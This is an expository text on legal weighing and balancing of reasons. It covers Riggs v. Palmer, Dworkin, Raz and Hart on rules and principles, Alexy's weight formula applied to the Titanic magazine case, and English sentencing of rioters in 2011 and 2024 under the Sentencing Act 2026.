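The model needs only five arguments about the bill. Writing a rule for each group, as Prakken had done in an earlier analysis of the debate, takes ten rules, seven for the bill and three against. But the model's preference order still has to rank the groups. Counting the members of each group ranks them with one short rule, but it gives a symbolic benefit the same importance as an unjustly severe sentence. A more realistic ranking might need a separate judgment for each pair of opposing groups. Prakken leaves the design of efficient procedures to later work.

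Counting also brings back the problem of overlap. Supporters could split Norms into one argument about norms against violence and another about norms against theft. In the first row of the table, this would turn a defeat into a tie without adding anything new. Ranking the pair no higher than the original argument can prevent this, but someone first has to recognise that the two overlap.

Prakken changed his mind about when arguments count together. In an example from 2005, Albert testifies that he saw a suspect in Amsterdam's Vondelpark at 9:00, and another witness testifies that she or he saw the suspect at the city's Central Station at 10:30. Each statement entails that the suspect was in Amsterdam that morning. Prakken argued that the testimonies could not combine to support this conclusion, because combining deductive arguments adds nothing, and that the contrary intuition was mistaken.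 In 2019 he accepted the intuition. The final step is deductive, but both testimonies can be doubted, so if a third witness denies that the suspect was in the city, we should weigh the first two together against the third.

The later model can also address Prakken's earlier worry that, in the sale of a rented house, the buyers' urgent need could not combine with the excluded contract principle. Prakken adds a rule by which the new reason undercuts the exclusion of the old one. With the weights used earlier, and the full weight of 5 for protection in the sale case, this rule ends a tenancy that would otherwise continue. The logic permits the rule but does not require it. A court that adopts it lets any new reason on the buyers' side revive a principle that the legislature had already judged too weak.

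## Legal principles in court: Riggs v. Palmer and the Titanic magazine case

The Dutch legislature had weighed the principles behind its rule about leases. But in 1889, New York's highest court had to apply a statute on wills to a situation that lawmakers had probably never considered when they wrote it.

### The murderer's inheritance

Francis Palmer, a farmer, made a will in 1880. He left small legacies to his two daughters, Mrs Riggs and Mrs Preston, and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him. Two years later Elmer, aged sixteen, poisoned Francis because he feared that Francis would change the will. Elmer served four years for second-degree murder. The daughters sued to stop him from inheriting. The court opened its opinion by reducing the dispute to one question about the property, "can he have it?" (City Tech OpenLab, *Riggs v. Palmer*, 2024).

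The will was valid, and no New York statute disqualified murderers from inheriting, so in 1887 a lower court had ruled for Elmer. Its judges wrote that the case might prompt lawmakers to disqualify such heirs, but that a court could not do so itself (judgment excerpted in Counsel Stack's *Preston v. Palmer*).

The higher court reversed this decision. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, Judge Earl conceded that the statutes, "if literally construed", gave the property to the murderer. But he argued that the legislature wanted to let people choose who receives their property, and could never have intended to benefit someone who killed to make a will take effect. Earl borrowed a method from Francis Bacon, in which the judge imagines asking the lawmaker whether the statute covers the case and answers as an upright and reasonable person would. He also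 argued that all laws "may be controlled in their operation and effect by general, fundamental maxims", including the maxim that nobody may profit from their own wrong.

Judge Gray dissented because the legislature had prescribed exactly how people make, alter and revoke wills, and he thought this left courts no room to consult their consciences. He argued that giving the estate to the daughters would write a new will for Francis and add to a punishment that the law had already fixed. On punishment, Earl replied that the court took no property from Elmer and only stopped him from acquiring some. Most American courts at first rejected the ruling because they were concerned about judicial overreach.

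Dworkin's *The Model of Rules* (1967) made the case famous among philosophers. He used it to argue against the view, which he attributed to Hart, that the law is a system of rules. The maxim about wrongdoing is not a rule in Dworkin's sense, because the law sometimes lets people profit from their wrongs. For example, someone who occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. The maxim remains valid despite such cases because it only counts in favour of a result. Yet the judges in Riggs treated it as something they had to take into account. Dworkin concluded that judges may have a legal duty to decide a case one way even when no settled rule requires it.

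### Outweighed or blocked?

In Earl's first argument, the statute never covered Elmer because an unwritten exception for murderers blocked it, so he had no claim to be outweighed. In the second, the statute did cover him, and the natural reading is that he had a claim but the maxim outweighed it.

The daughters win either way. But suppose Francis had lived another week, learned who had poisoned him, and told a neighbour that he still wanted Elmer to have the farm. Suppose also that a spoken wish has no legal effect by itself. If the maxim only outweighs the will, the will still counts, and Francis's forgiveness might strengthen Elmer's case enough for him to inherit. If the murder blocks the will, only the spoken wish is left, and Elmer gets nothing.

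Perhaps the exception should not extend to a murderer whose victim forgave him, but a judge can only settle that by weighing the reasons again. According to Feteris in *Weighing and Balancing in the Justification of Judicial Decisions*, judges normally apply a statute literally, for the sake of legal certainty. If this would defeat the statute's own goals, they weigh the literal application against one that serves those goals. If the second has stronger reasons behind it, the judge restates the rule with an exception. Weighing therefore determines whether there is an exception, and the exception then blocks the rule.

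This fits Earl's first argument well but his second less well, because the maxim comes from outside the statute on wills and is not one of its goals. Still, a judge could weigh the maxim against legal certainty in the same way and reach the same exception.

Gray's dissent also relies on blocking, but in the other direction, since he thought the statute excluded considerations of conscience, however strong. The Dutch sale rule excluded principles that its makers had weighed, but New York's legislature had probably never considered murderous heirs. Gray therefore had to make the broader claim that the legislature had taken "entire control" of the subject of wills.

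### Raz's criticism of Dworkin

Raz objected that rules conflict and need weighing just as principles do. For example, one rule forbids assault and another permits it in self-defence. When someone hits an attacker, Raz argued, the judge has to prefer the more important rule. Rules can also conflict with principles. The rule that lets a long-term trespasser become the owner conflicts with the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. Raz preferred to distinguish rules from principles by specificity, with rules prescribing more specific acts than principles do.

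Dworkin replied that an exception does not conflict with its rule. The rules on assault and self-defence together settle the result, and no judge has to ask which matters more. He treated the rule about trespassers as a compromise that already reflects the maxim, since without the maxim the law might have let them become owners much sooner. When a court considers overruling an established rule, he said, it weighs the principles that favour keeping the rule, including respect for precedent, against those that favour changing it, and does not weigh the rule itself.

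The reply is convincing for self-defence. Nobody thinks there was a good case for convicting a person who fought off an attacker, and that it was only narrowly outweighed. The reply is less convincing for Riggs, where no one had stated the exception before the court needed it. Hart argued that if the maxim can defeat the rule on wills, the rule is not all-or-nothing. Like a principle, it can be defeated in one case and still determine the outcome of others. Hart thought it made no difference if the court weighed the maxim against the principles behind the rule instead, because the rule would still be defeated whenever those principles were outweighed. He concluded that rules and principles differ only in degree, as Verheij and colleagues do with their spectrum.

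Endicott (2001), in *Are there any Rules?*, reads Dworkin's theory differently. On that theory, if Riggs was rightly decided, there never was a rule that the person named in a valid will receives the legacy, so the maxim had no rule to outweigh. But if unforeseen exceptions like this show that there was no rule, the law has hardly any rules. Even Dworkin's own example, that a will needs three witnesses, might not be one. Endicott imagines that Elmer shoots a witness to stop him from signing Francis's new will, and that Francis dies before anyone can find a replacement. A court might well uphold the new will with two signatures.

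The alternative is to accept that a rule can bind people even though nobody can list its exceptions in advance. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* attributes this position to Hart and develops a logical framework for it. Defaults, too, can apply without a list of exceptions fixed in advance.

### Alexy's weight formula

Dworkin said that principles have weight but gave no method for comparing them. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed one. *Values and Factors in Legal Balancing* (Araszkiewicz, 2011) explains that Alexy understands principles as optimisation requirements. A principle of free expression, for example, requires the state to realise free expression as far as the facts and the rest of the law allow. The rest of the law includes other principles, so when principles conflict, they must be balanced against each other.

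Alexy developed his method for constitutional rights. Courts in many countries test a restriction on a right in three steps, which Borowski, in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, sets out. They ask whether the restriction promotes a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would promote it as well, and whether the restriction costs the right more than the aim justifies. For the last step, Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, states a law of balancing: the more a measure sets back one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. His weight formula turns this into arithmetic. In a slightly simplified version of Borowski's notation, it is:

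RW = (I₁ × AW₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × AW₂ × R₂)

- Principle 1 is the one that the measure interferes with, and principle 2 is the one that it serves.
- I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with principle 1. I₂ is how seriously principle 2 would suffer without the measure.
- AW₁ and AW₂ are the abstract weights of the two principles, meaning their importance apart from any particular case. The right to life, for instance, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes.
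- R₁ and R₂ measure how reliable the assumptions are about the measure's effects on each principle.
- RW is the relative weight of principle 1. If it is above 1, principle 1 prevails. If it is below 1, principle 2 prevails. If it is exactly 1, they tie.

Alexy gives a light interference the value 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4, and he uses the same scale for abstract weights. Reliability is 1 for certain assumptions, ½ for plausible ones and ¼ for ones that are merely not evidently false, so doubt about the assumptions supporting a principle reduces that principle's weight. Abstract weights and reliabilities cancel out when they are equal on both sides.

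A German tobacco case shows the formula's simplest use. The Federal Constitutional Court regarded compulsory health warnings as a light interference (1) with the producers' freedom to pursue their occupation, while the health risks of smoking were serious (4). The producers' freedom therefore has a relative weight of 1 ÷ 4, so the warnings are constitutional.

### The officer and the satirical magazine

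Free expression and personal dignity are harder to measure than risks to health. After a paraplegic reserve officer completed a period of active duty, the satirical magazine *Titanic* called him a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks in damages. The magazine complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 1992 the court weighed the magazine's freedom of expression against the officer's right of personality, which protects his dignity.

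In Alexy's reconstruction of the decision, damages seriously interfered with free expression, because the prospect of paying again could make the magazine's staff less willing to work as they had before. I₁ is therefore 4 for both insults. "Born murderer" belonged to a running joke in which the magazine gave people absurd birth names, such as "born citizen" for Germany's president, Richard von Weizsäcker. In that context, the court found at most a moderate injury to the officer. But "cripple" was humiliating, and the court found that injury serious.

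| Insult | Interference with free expression | Injury to the officer | Relative weight of free expression | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Born murderer" | Serious (4) | Moderate (2), perhaps light (1) | 2, perhaps 4 | No damages |
| "Cripple" | Serious (4) | Serious (4) | 1 | The award may stand |

The officer kept his damages for the second insult even though the two sides tied. Borowski explains that a measure is disproportionate only if the interference outweighs the aim, so a tie favours the public authority, which here was the Düsseldorf court. He adds that the structure of balancing does not require this choice, which is a substantive one about who gets the benefit of the doubt. If the Düsseldorf judges had refused damages for "cripple", the same choice would apparently have protected their refusal.

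Alexy thought that the word "cripple" undermined the officer's dignity and was worse than serious. His finer scale divides each of the three grades into three, giving nine steps whose values double from 1 to 256. If the insult is very serious (256) and the damages fall one step below (128), free expression has a relative weight of ½ and the officer wins outright. The tie may therefore only reflect how coarse the three-step scale is.

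Free expression outweighed the officer's interest in the dispute over "born murderer", but his interest still applied. Suppose the same article had also moderately violated his privacy by revealing details from his medical file. Borowski reports that the formula adds the weights of principles on the same side. Free expression would then have a relative weight of 4 ÷ (2 + 2) = 1, and an award of damages could stand, although neither injury could justify it alone. If the joke had instead blocked the officer's complaint about the insult, only the privacy violation would count, and the magazine would win by 4 to 2. Before adding the two injuries, judges would have to check that they were not counting the same humiliation twice.

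The formula has no number to represent a blocked reason. The lowest intensity is 1, and an intensity of zero for the injury to the officer would require dividing by zero. A court therefore has to remove any blocked reasons before calculating.

### How weighing creates rules

Alexy holds that each balancing of principles produces a rule, and he calls this the law of competing principles. As Borowski states it, if one principle takes precedence over another in circumstances C and supports result Q there, a rule applies with C as its condition and Q as its result. The first half of the *Titanic* decision produces roughly the rule that a magazine does not have to pay damages if it insults someone only moderately, as part of an obvious running joke.

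A later court facing the same circumstances can apply this rule directly. The victim's dignity is as much at stake as the officer's was, but the court does not weigh it again. Weighing in the first case therefore leads to blocking in the next, as it did with the Dutch sale rule. In Riggs, the weighing produced a rule that murderers cannot inherit under their victims' wills. Dworkin agreed that one could describe the decision this way, and he stressed that the rule did not exist before the decision.

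The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Stern/Strauß-decision (coerced democrat case)* (1990) comes close to stating such a rule. According to its headnotes, opinions that amount to insults routinely yield to the protection of personality, and criticism becomes an insult when it goes beyond polemic and belittles the person. A judge who accepts this mainly has to classify the words. Classifying "cripple" as an insult in this sense almost decides the case, although "routinely" leaves some room for free expression to prevail.

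How much a rule blocks depends on which facts the court includes in C. If C records every fact about the magazine, the officer and the joke, the rule will hardly ever apply again. If C includes only a few facts, the rule may cover a case in which another fact ought to matter, such as one where a magazine repeats the joke every week about the same private individual. Borowski therefore treats the rule as definitive only if the balancing took account of every relevant principle and fact. Otherwise the rule is only partly worked out, and a new consideration can reopen the balancing.

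A tie does not produce a rule of this kind, because neither principle takes precedence. On the three-step scale, the second half of the *Titanic* decision establishes only that courts may award damages for such an insult.

Endicott doubts that even a clear victory produces a lasting rule on Dworkin's theory. He imagines a second case with identical facts a month after Riggs. As he reads Dworkin, the earlier decision does not settle this case, since the judge still has to ask whether any reasons of principle favour departing from it. The second murderer would presumably lose too, but the judge would still have to weigh whether to uphold the will. On Feteris's account, judges have a stronger reason to follow the first result. They must be able to apply the criteria that justified a decision to similar cases, so a judge who finds no relevant difference has to reach the same verdict.

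### Objections to judicial balancing

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that there are no rational standards for weighing, so judges weigh either arbitrarily or unreflectively, out of habit. The constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink likewise thought balancing was ultimately a matter of subjective decisions. Alexy answers that courts give intelligible reasons for calling an interference light or serious, as the court in the *Titanic* case did when it pointed to the other mock birth names. He compares balancing with the ordinary application of a rule. A judge can use logic to get from "whoever murders receives a life sentence" to a sentence for a particular defendant, but not to establish that the killing was murder. In both cases the formal scheme shows which premises need support, and judges have to support them by argument.

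This shows that balancing need not be arbitrary, but careful judges may still disagree. Alexy admits that one can dispute the rating of "born murderer". If a judge regards that insult as serious too, the sides tie and the officer could keep his damages for both insults.

**Arbitrary numbers.** Alexy says that the numbers only illustrate judgments. When only two intensities matter, any increasing scale gives the same winner, but once the formula adds or multiplies, the choice of numbers can change the result. With the values 1, 2 and 4, the insult and the violation of privacy together tied with free expression. With 1, 2 and 3 they would win 4 to 3, and with 1, 3 and 9 they would lose 6 to 9.

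Alexy defends steeply rising values with the example of life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, a very serious interference with freedom for a trivial reason. On the nine-step scale, the formula gives freedom a relative weight of 256, whereas subtracting values on a scale from 1 to 9 gives it a lead of only 8. He thinks the larger figure better reflects how the force of a right grows as interference with it becomes more serious. This supports a steep scale, but it doesn't explain why each value should be double the one before.

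Alexy also uses the formula to infer values that a court has not stated. The Constitutional Court upheld the criminal ban on cannabis although it regarded the legislature's factual assumptions as no more than plausible. With a reliability of ½, even a serious danger to public health has a weight of only 2, so the ban could be constitutional only if its interference with liberty was at most moderate. People can test this inference, even if it fits the numbers to the verdict, as a sceptic will say. If the inference is right, the court should not rate a similar ban as a serious interference in another case.

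Sartor's ranking logic with Prakken compares reasons without numbers, though it cannot add them together. Araszkiewicz describes a later model of Sartor's that compares two decisions by the differences between them. It multiplies the gain or loss in each value at stake by that value's weight, then adds up the results. The first decision is better if the total is positive. Only the sign of the total matters, so rough estimates may be enough. If awarding damages harms free expression by between 3 and 5 and benefits the officer by between 1 and 2, then refusing them is better whatever the exact figures are.

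**Incommensurable values.** The legal scholar Alexander Aleinikoff's objection to balancing suggests that a sum of money and a cruel joke may have too little in common to compare. Alexy replies that judges do not compare these things directly, but compare their importance from the point of view of the constitution, which gives them a shared scale. But a shared point of view guarantees only that the judges are answering the same question. A scale with three steps can also hide incomparability. An award of 13,000 marks instead of 12,000 would still be a serious interference and still tie with a serious insult. As with Sartre's student, a tie that survives small changes on one side is weak evidence that the two sides are equal.

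**Rights as mere interests.** Other critics fear that balancing takes away the special force of rights, because a large enough public interest can always override them. Alexy expects the steep scale to prevent this, since hardly anything can justify an extremely serious interference. But this protection is limited if the weights on each side add up. On the nine-step scale, two interests of weight 128 match a right of weight 256, and so do 256 trivial interests of weight 1. Ruling this out would require stopping trivial interests from combining against a right, which amounts to blocking them.

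Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde made the opposite complaint, that balancing gives judges too much power over elected parliaments. Borowski replies that the theory leaves parliaments discretion, partly through ties. Three of the nine possible pairs of values tie on the three-step scale, but only nine of 81 tie on the finer one, so judges who use the finer scale leave parliaments less discretion.

Feteris complains that judges often say they had strong arguments for one side without explaining why those arguments were stronger. Silva Sampaio (2021) makes this the central problem in *Brute balancing, proportionality and meta-weighing of reasons*. He considers the most important step to be a second-order weighing, which justifies the values used in the formula. He also holds that reasons, rather than principles, carry weight, and that circumstances can disable a reason or change its weight.

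In the *Titanic* case, the mock birth names attenuated the officer's complaint about "born murderer". A second-order argument would be about how much they attenuated it, and whether readers who opened the magazine at that page would even notice the joke. Weighing the answers would still take judgment, but the parties would have something more definite to argue about than whether free expression matters more than dignity.

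## Sentencing after the 2011 English riots

Prakken's poor thief is hypothetical, but English judges have sentenced many real people who stole during riots. In August 2011, armed police in London shot Mark Duggan dead. Peaceful protests turned violent, and over the next few days people looted shops in cities across England. A year later, courts had sentenced 2,138 people for their part in the disorder, according to Lightowlers and Quirk's *The 2011 English ‘Riots’*. Some were very young, had no criminal record or had taken almost nothing. These facts normally lower a sentence, so the cases show how judges treat them when a much stronger reason supports a harsher one.

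### R v Blackshaw

In October 2011 the Court of Appeal decided ten appeals together in *R v Blackshaw*. Two offenders had used Facebook to call for riots that never took place, five had committed burglary and three had handled stolen goods. *Court of Appeal upholds 7 of 10 riot sentences, including Facebook cases* (Obiter J, 2011) reports that the court upheld the seven sentences for the Facebook and burglary offences and halved the three for handling.

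English judges must follow the guidelines of the Sentencing Council, an official body, unless that would be contrary to the interests of justice. For each grade of an offence, a guideline gives a range of sentences well within the statutory maximum. Law Gazette's *Principles* reports that the court went above these ranges mainly because nobody had written them with nationwide disorder in mind. Higher sentences were therefore "not only appropriate, but inevitable". The court added that the context of a crime is part of the offender's culpability. Context can be powerful mitigation, as in a genuine mercy killing, or make the crime much worse, as in a riot. The sentences also had to deter others from joining in.

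In Prakken's example, the theft rule's maximum of 6 years still applies during a riot, whereas sentencing in *Blackshaw* went above the guideline maximum. Pina-Sanchez, Lightowlers and Roberts, in *Exploring the Punitive Surge*, describe a man who stole a camera worth less than £300 from a shop in Manchester. He had no previous convictions and pleaded guilty. The guideline range for such a burglary ran from a fine to six months in prison, but the trial judge gave him 20 months and the Court of Appeal upheld the sentence. If he received the usual one-third reduction for an early plea, the judge must have started from 30 months, five times the top of the range.

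The court held that the sentencing range did not apply to crimes committed during the riot, so the riot blocked the range. The only maximum left was the statutory one, ten years for burgling a building that is not a home. Removing the range's maximum because of a riot is easier to defend than removing the poor thief's maximum because of poverty, since a riot, unlike poverty, is a reason for a longer sentence.

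A different objection to the court's approach is that, as Lightowlers and Quirk point out, under a general guideline on seriousness judges were to assess each offence by its own harm and culpability, and not as part of a "collective social harm". The combined effect of many similar offences could influence the general level of sentences, but judges were not to lengthen an individual's sentence because of it. This looks like an exclusionary rule against the reason the court relied on. One possible reply is that each looter causes part of the wider harm because, as a judge put it after a later riot, each act of mass disorder "inflames and encourages others". That justifies some increase, but it less clearly justifies holding a first offender responsible for the riot as a whole.

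### Youth, good character and small thefts

The court still took mitigation into account. If the riot had blocked it too, two looters who differed only in age or criminal record should have received the same sentence. The court noted that none of the ten offenders was a child, and that different considerations apply to children. It upheld one young burglar's sentence after "making due allowances for his age and his personal disadvantages". An 18-year-old burglar with convictions for robbery and attempted robbery received 12 months, while a 25-year-old with no relevant record received 20. Their crimes may have differed in other ways, but these sentences are hard to explain if only the riot counted.

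Good character counted for less than usual. The court was following *R v Caird*, a riot case from 1970. According to Lowenstein's *Emotive Riot Sentencing Remarks* (2016), the principle in *Caird* is that judges may feel for young men of good character whose lives a conviction will damage, but the wider public interest matters more and reduces the effect of such mitigation. On this account, the public interest both outweighs the mitigation and attenuates it. In another riot case, from 1987, the Court of Appeal shortened every sentence after hearing arguments about youth, remorse, stable jobs and early guilty pleas. Lowenstein nevertheless finds that judges in riot appeals mostly reject mitigation, and counts 90 negative remarks against 30 positive ones. But we can infer little from a count of remarks about how many months each consideration was worth.

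The low value of stolen goods lost the most influence on sentencing. Before the riots, the camera's low value would have put the thief in a grade with a six-month maximum. Once the court had set that range aside, the low value no longer limited the sentence. It could still have been a reason for leniency, but a much weaker one.

The riot counted more heavily against some offenders than others. The court distinguished crimes intrinsic to the disorder, such as looting a smashed shop, from crimes that merely arose out of it. One of the three handlers of stolen goods had a bag containing about £500 worth of stolen clothes. His crime stemmed from the riot but was not intrinsic to it, so the court cut his sentence from 16 months to 8. A simple priority for riot cases over other cases could not produce this result, because it would treat everyone under the riot rule alike.

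Lightowlers and Quirk object that the court never explained its figures. It declared each burglary sentence to be within the appropriate range, when it could have started from the sentence each crime would ordinarily have received and then added something for the riot. As a result, it is impossible to tell how much a "due allowance" for youth reduced a sentence, or whether good character took off several months or a few days.

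### The steps of a sentence

Guidelines are meant to make this arithmetic visible. The Sentencing Council's current guideline on *Aggravated burglary* covers burglars who carry a weapon. Suppose Leon breaks into an empty workshop at night with a knife in his pocket and takes some tools. He is on bail for another offence. He is also the only carer for his father, and he regrets what he did. The judge would work out his sentence roughly as follows:

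1. Choose a category. The judge grades the harm and Leon's culpability, each on a scale of three. Suppose the harm is in the lowest grade and his culpability in the middle one.
2. Find the starting point and range. For this category the starting point is 4 years and the range is 2 to 6 years.
3. Adjust for aggravating and mitigating factors. The guideline lists factors but does not say how many months each is worth. Suppose the judge adds 4 months because Leon was on bail, and subtracts 10 for his remorse and his father's needs. That gives 48 + 4 − 10 = 42 months.
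4. Reduce the sentence for a guilty plea. Leon pleaded guilty at the first opportunity, so the judge takes off a third, which leaves 28 months.
5. Decide whether Leon must go to prison at once or whether to suspend the sentence. An offender with a suspended sentence stays out of prison unless he commits another offence or breaks the conditions.

In the third step, the judge combines the factors. Leon's mitigation outweighs the fact that he was on bail, but being on bail still lengthens his sentence. If the mitigation had blocked that factor, the judge would have subtracted 10 months from 48 and reached 38 months instead of 42.

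The guilty plea works differently because it reduces the sentence reached so far by a fraction. It is never weighed against the seriousness of the crime, and it reduces the effect of every earlier factor, so the 4 months for being on bail add only 2 months and 20 days to Leon's final sentence.

After the riots, the Sentencing Council made public disorder part of the first step in sentencing ordinary burglary. Its guideline, which took effect in January 2012, lists public disorder as a sign of greater harm. *Burglary Annex B*, the Council's 2021 draft of a revised guideline, lists public disorder under the highest grade of harm, and stealing nothing or only items of low value under the lowest. A looter who takes a pair of socks from a house would show features of both grades.

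In *Ozzie Cush & Ors v R* (2024), the Court of Appeal explained that judges faced with such a mixture choose the category that most resembles the case, and may then adjust the starting point for a feature that belongs to a lower category. The low value of the socks can therefore shorten the sentence even if it does not put the case in a lower category. In 2011, the rule that gave low value its main effect did not apply because of the riot. Under a guideline that includes riots, the riot outweighs low value but does not stop it from counting.

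Lightowlers and Quirk would have preferred the Council to put public disorder in the middle category. They think putting it in the highest category obliges judges to be harsh even with people on the edge of a riot, and so carries the severity of 2011 into later sentences.

### Mitigation after the 2024 riots

The 2024 judgment concerned another wave of riots, which began after an attacker fatally stabbed three girls at a dance class in Southport that July. Misinformation and far-right sentiment fuelled the violence in towns across England. Four offenders asked the Court of Appeal to reduce their sentences. None of them was a thief, but the judgment includes the calculations that *Blackshaw* lacked.

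Dylan Willis, who was 18, broke the window of a Chinese takeaway with a brick. The guideline for violent disorder gave a starting point of 36 months. The trial judge added 3 months because the violence was so widespread, then subtracted 18 in mitigation because Willis was immature, had a low IQ, had grown up partly in care and had handed himself in to the police. The judge reduced the remaining 21 months by a third, to 14, because Willis had pleaded guilty.

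| Offender | Before personal mitigation | After mitigation | After guilty plea | Outcome of the appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Willis | 39 months | 21 months | 14 months | Suspended |
| Temesgen | Upper part of a range of 24 to 48 months | 21 months | 14 months | Immediate custody |
| Williams | At or near the top of the same range | 39 months | 26 months | Immediate custody |
| Cush | Not stated | 16 months | 46 weeks | Immediate custody |

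If the riot had blocked Willis's mitigation, the judge would have reduced the sentence by a third, from 39 months to 26. At that time, courts could suspend only sentences of two years or less, so he would certainly have gone to prison. The mitigation was outweighed in the sense that he still received a custodial sentence, but it nearly halved the sentence's length and made suspension possible. The riot counted for more than the 3 months for the widespread violence, since the scale of the incident had already helped to determine the starting point.

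The Court of Appeal rejected a suggestion by some of the lawyers that a need for deterrence might rule out suspended sentences altogether. Judges have to consider all the features of a case, although in cases of serious disorder immediate custody may often be the only appropriate punishment. The court found Willis's case difficult, but concluded that his "exceptionally powerful" combination of mitigating features should have led the judge to suspend the sentence.

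Willis's youth and background therefore counted twice, once in shortening his sentence and again in suspending it. This is not necessarily a mistake, because the two decisions concern different questions. The eighteen-month reduction may fully reflect his reduced culpability but not the harm that prison might do to someone so easily led. But counting a feature a second time is harder to justify when it matters to both questions for the same reason.

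Aminadab Temesgen, aged 19, received a sentence of the same length, but it was not suspended. The trial judge accepted that most of the factors favouring suspension were present, but found the offence too serious for it. Temesgen had thrown two objects and covered his face. The court also described mitigation as weak in the case of Ozzie Cush, who had kicked a police officer. The judge was entitled to give much of Cush's mitigation, including his youth and poor mental health, "limited weight" because the kick was deliberate, rather than because of the riot.

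### Rules that block a factor

English sentencing also has rules that exclude some reasons from the weighing. The best known is the ban on counting the same factor twice. In the guideline on aggravated burglary, the Sentencing Council warns judges not to count a factor again if they used it to choose the category. Crimeline (2019) reports a case in which the judge had placed a series of burglaries in the top category partly because they required planning. Under the ban, that planning could not also raise the sentence within the category. The planning is still a reason for severity, but it has already had its effect. The Dutch sale rule excluded the principle of protecting tenants on similar grounds.

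It can be hard to tell whether two descriptions refer to the same fact. Paul Williams shouted at police during a riot in Sunderland and threw things at them. His lawyers argued that the judge had counted his participation twice, first in choosing the sentencing category and again as an aggravating factor. The Court of Appeal disagreed. The category depended on the scale and violence of the whole incident, which would have been the same if Williams had stood quietly at the back, so his own conduct was an additional reason for a harsher sentence.

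Double counting can also involve two sentences. LCCSA's *Sentencing* (2011) reports the case of Levesconte, who committed a burglary while under a suspended sentence for an earlier one. The judge activated the suspended sentence in full and also lengthened the new sentence because Levesconte had offended during the suspension. The Court of Appeal held that the judge should not have done both. Its objection depended on the full activation of the first sentence. If a judge activated none of it, the offender would not yet have been punished for the breach, and the judge could presumably lengthen the new sentence to reflect it.

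The ban applies to judges but not to prosecutors' earlier decisions. After the 2011 riots, the Crown Prosecution Service told its staff to charge looters with burglary rather than theft, partly to reflect the "serious context of the offence". Burglary carried a maximum sentence of ten years, compared with seven for theft. Judges then raised the sentences for burglary because of the same context. Lightowlers and Quirk describe a man who walked through the open door of a patisserie in Manchester, took an ice cream, disliked it and gave it to a passer-by. He received 16 months for burglary. They argue that the riot had made the authorities harsher at every stage, from arrest and bail to the choice of court, and that nobody considered the combined effect.

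Someone who commits a third domestic burglary must normally receive at least three years. For offences since 28 June 2022, the guideline *Domestic burglary* allows a lower sentence only in exceptional circumstances. Suppose the ordinary steps give 42 months before mitigation, and the offender's mitigation is worth 12 months. The sentence would be 30 months, but the minimum raises it to 36, before any reduction for a guilty plea, so half of the mitigation has no effect. If the steps had given 54 months, mitigation would reduce the sentence to 42 and the minimum would not affect it.

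The minimum therefore stops mitigation from reducing the sentence below a certain point, unless the mitigation is exceptional, in which case the judge may take all of it into account. Although Willis's case concerned suspension, it suggests how mitigation might qualify as exceptional. None of his difficulties was unique, but the court treated the combination as exceptional. If judges take the same approach to burglary, they will have to consider the mitigating facts together to decide whether the minimum limits their effect.

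English guidelines normally treat good character as a mitigating factor, but they also allow judges to treat it as aggravating if the offender used it to commit or conceal the crime. If a cleaner uses her good reputation to persuade an elderly man to give her his keys, and then burgles his house, she may receive a longer sentence because of that reputation. A rule that only blocked good character from counting as mitigation would deny her a reduction but would not lengthen her sentence.

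One could avoid the reversal by treating the cleaner's clean record and her abuse of the man's trust as separate reasons. The record might remain a weak reason for leniency, while the abuse of trust is a stronger reason for severity. This description can lead to the same sentence as the reversal, but the two differ if the cleaner had a criminal record and only pretended to have a good reputation. She would have abused his trust just as badly, but she would have no good character to count against her.

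### Short sentences since 2026

Parliament has since limited the weighing that decided the appeals over suspension. Section 1 of the Sentencing Act 2026 requires courts to suspend any prison sentence of 12 months or less unless there are exceptional circumstances (Guildhall Chambers, *The Sentencing Act 2026 new sentencing provisions*, 2026). These circumstances must relate to the offence or the offender and must justify sending the person to prison, according to 25 Bedford Row's *Sentencing after the Sentencing Act 2026*. According to Paul Robinson Solicitors' *What is the new Sentencing Act 2026*, the rule covers adults convicted on or after 22 March 2026 but does not apply at all in some cases, such as when the defendant is already in custody.

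The main argument for the change is that short sentences do more harm than good. Prison Reform Trust's *Presumption to suspend short sentences comes into force* (2026) cites Ministry of Justice evidence that people on community orders reoffend less. This argument is about short sentences in general, and a judge who doubts that it holds for a particular burglar cannot simply weigh it against the need to punish him. The judge's doubt matters only if something about the case is exceptional.

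Cush's sentence of 46 weeks would now come under this rule. In 2024, his judge compared the reasons for and against suspending it and found that the circumstances of the case clearly outweighed the reasons for suspension. Today the judge would have to find those circumstances exceptional to refuse suspension. The same test would apply to the three handlers in *Blackshaw*, whose sentences were reduced to 6, 8 and 9 months.

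*Blackshaw* suggests that a riot might be exceptional, since the court thought that the riots took ordinary crimes out of their usual context. But a court that sentences hundreds of looters in the same month will find that the cases look much alike, so the disorder qualifies only if "exceptional" means unusual among all offences rather than among riot offences. The second condition would still apply, and a court could decide that a riot was exceptional but did not justify imprisoning someone who had looked after a stolen television.

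The new rule makes small differences in sentence length matter more around 12 months. If mitigation reduces a burglar's sentence from 15 months to 14, his term is slightly shorter, whether served or suspended. If it reduces the sentence from 13 months to 12, the court must normally suspend it. The mitigation is no stronger in the second case, but its effect is much greater. The Howard League's *What is changing under the Sentencing Act 2026 and when* also reports that judges can now suspend sentences of up to three years, so Williams's 26 months would no longer rule out suspension.

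### The riot sentences in numbers

Individual appeals may not be typical, so it helps to look at the riot cases as a group. Lightowlers and Quirk report Ministry of Justice figures that compare these cases with similar offences in 2010.

| | Similar offences in 2010 | 2011 riot cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate custody, magistrates' courts | 12% | 36% |
| Immediate custody, Crown Court | 33% | 85% |
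| Average custodial sentence, magistrates' courts | 2.5 months | 6.6 months |
| Average custodial sentence, Crown Court | 11.3 months | 19.6 months |
| Average custodial sentence, all courts | 3.7 months | 17.1 months |

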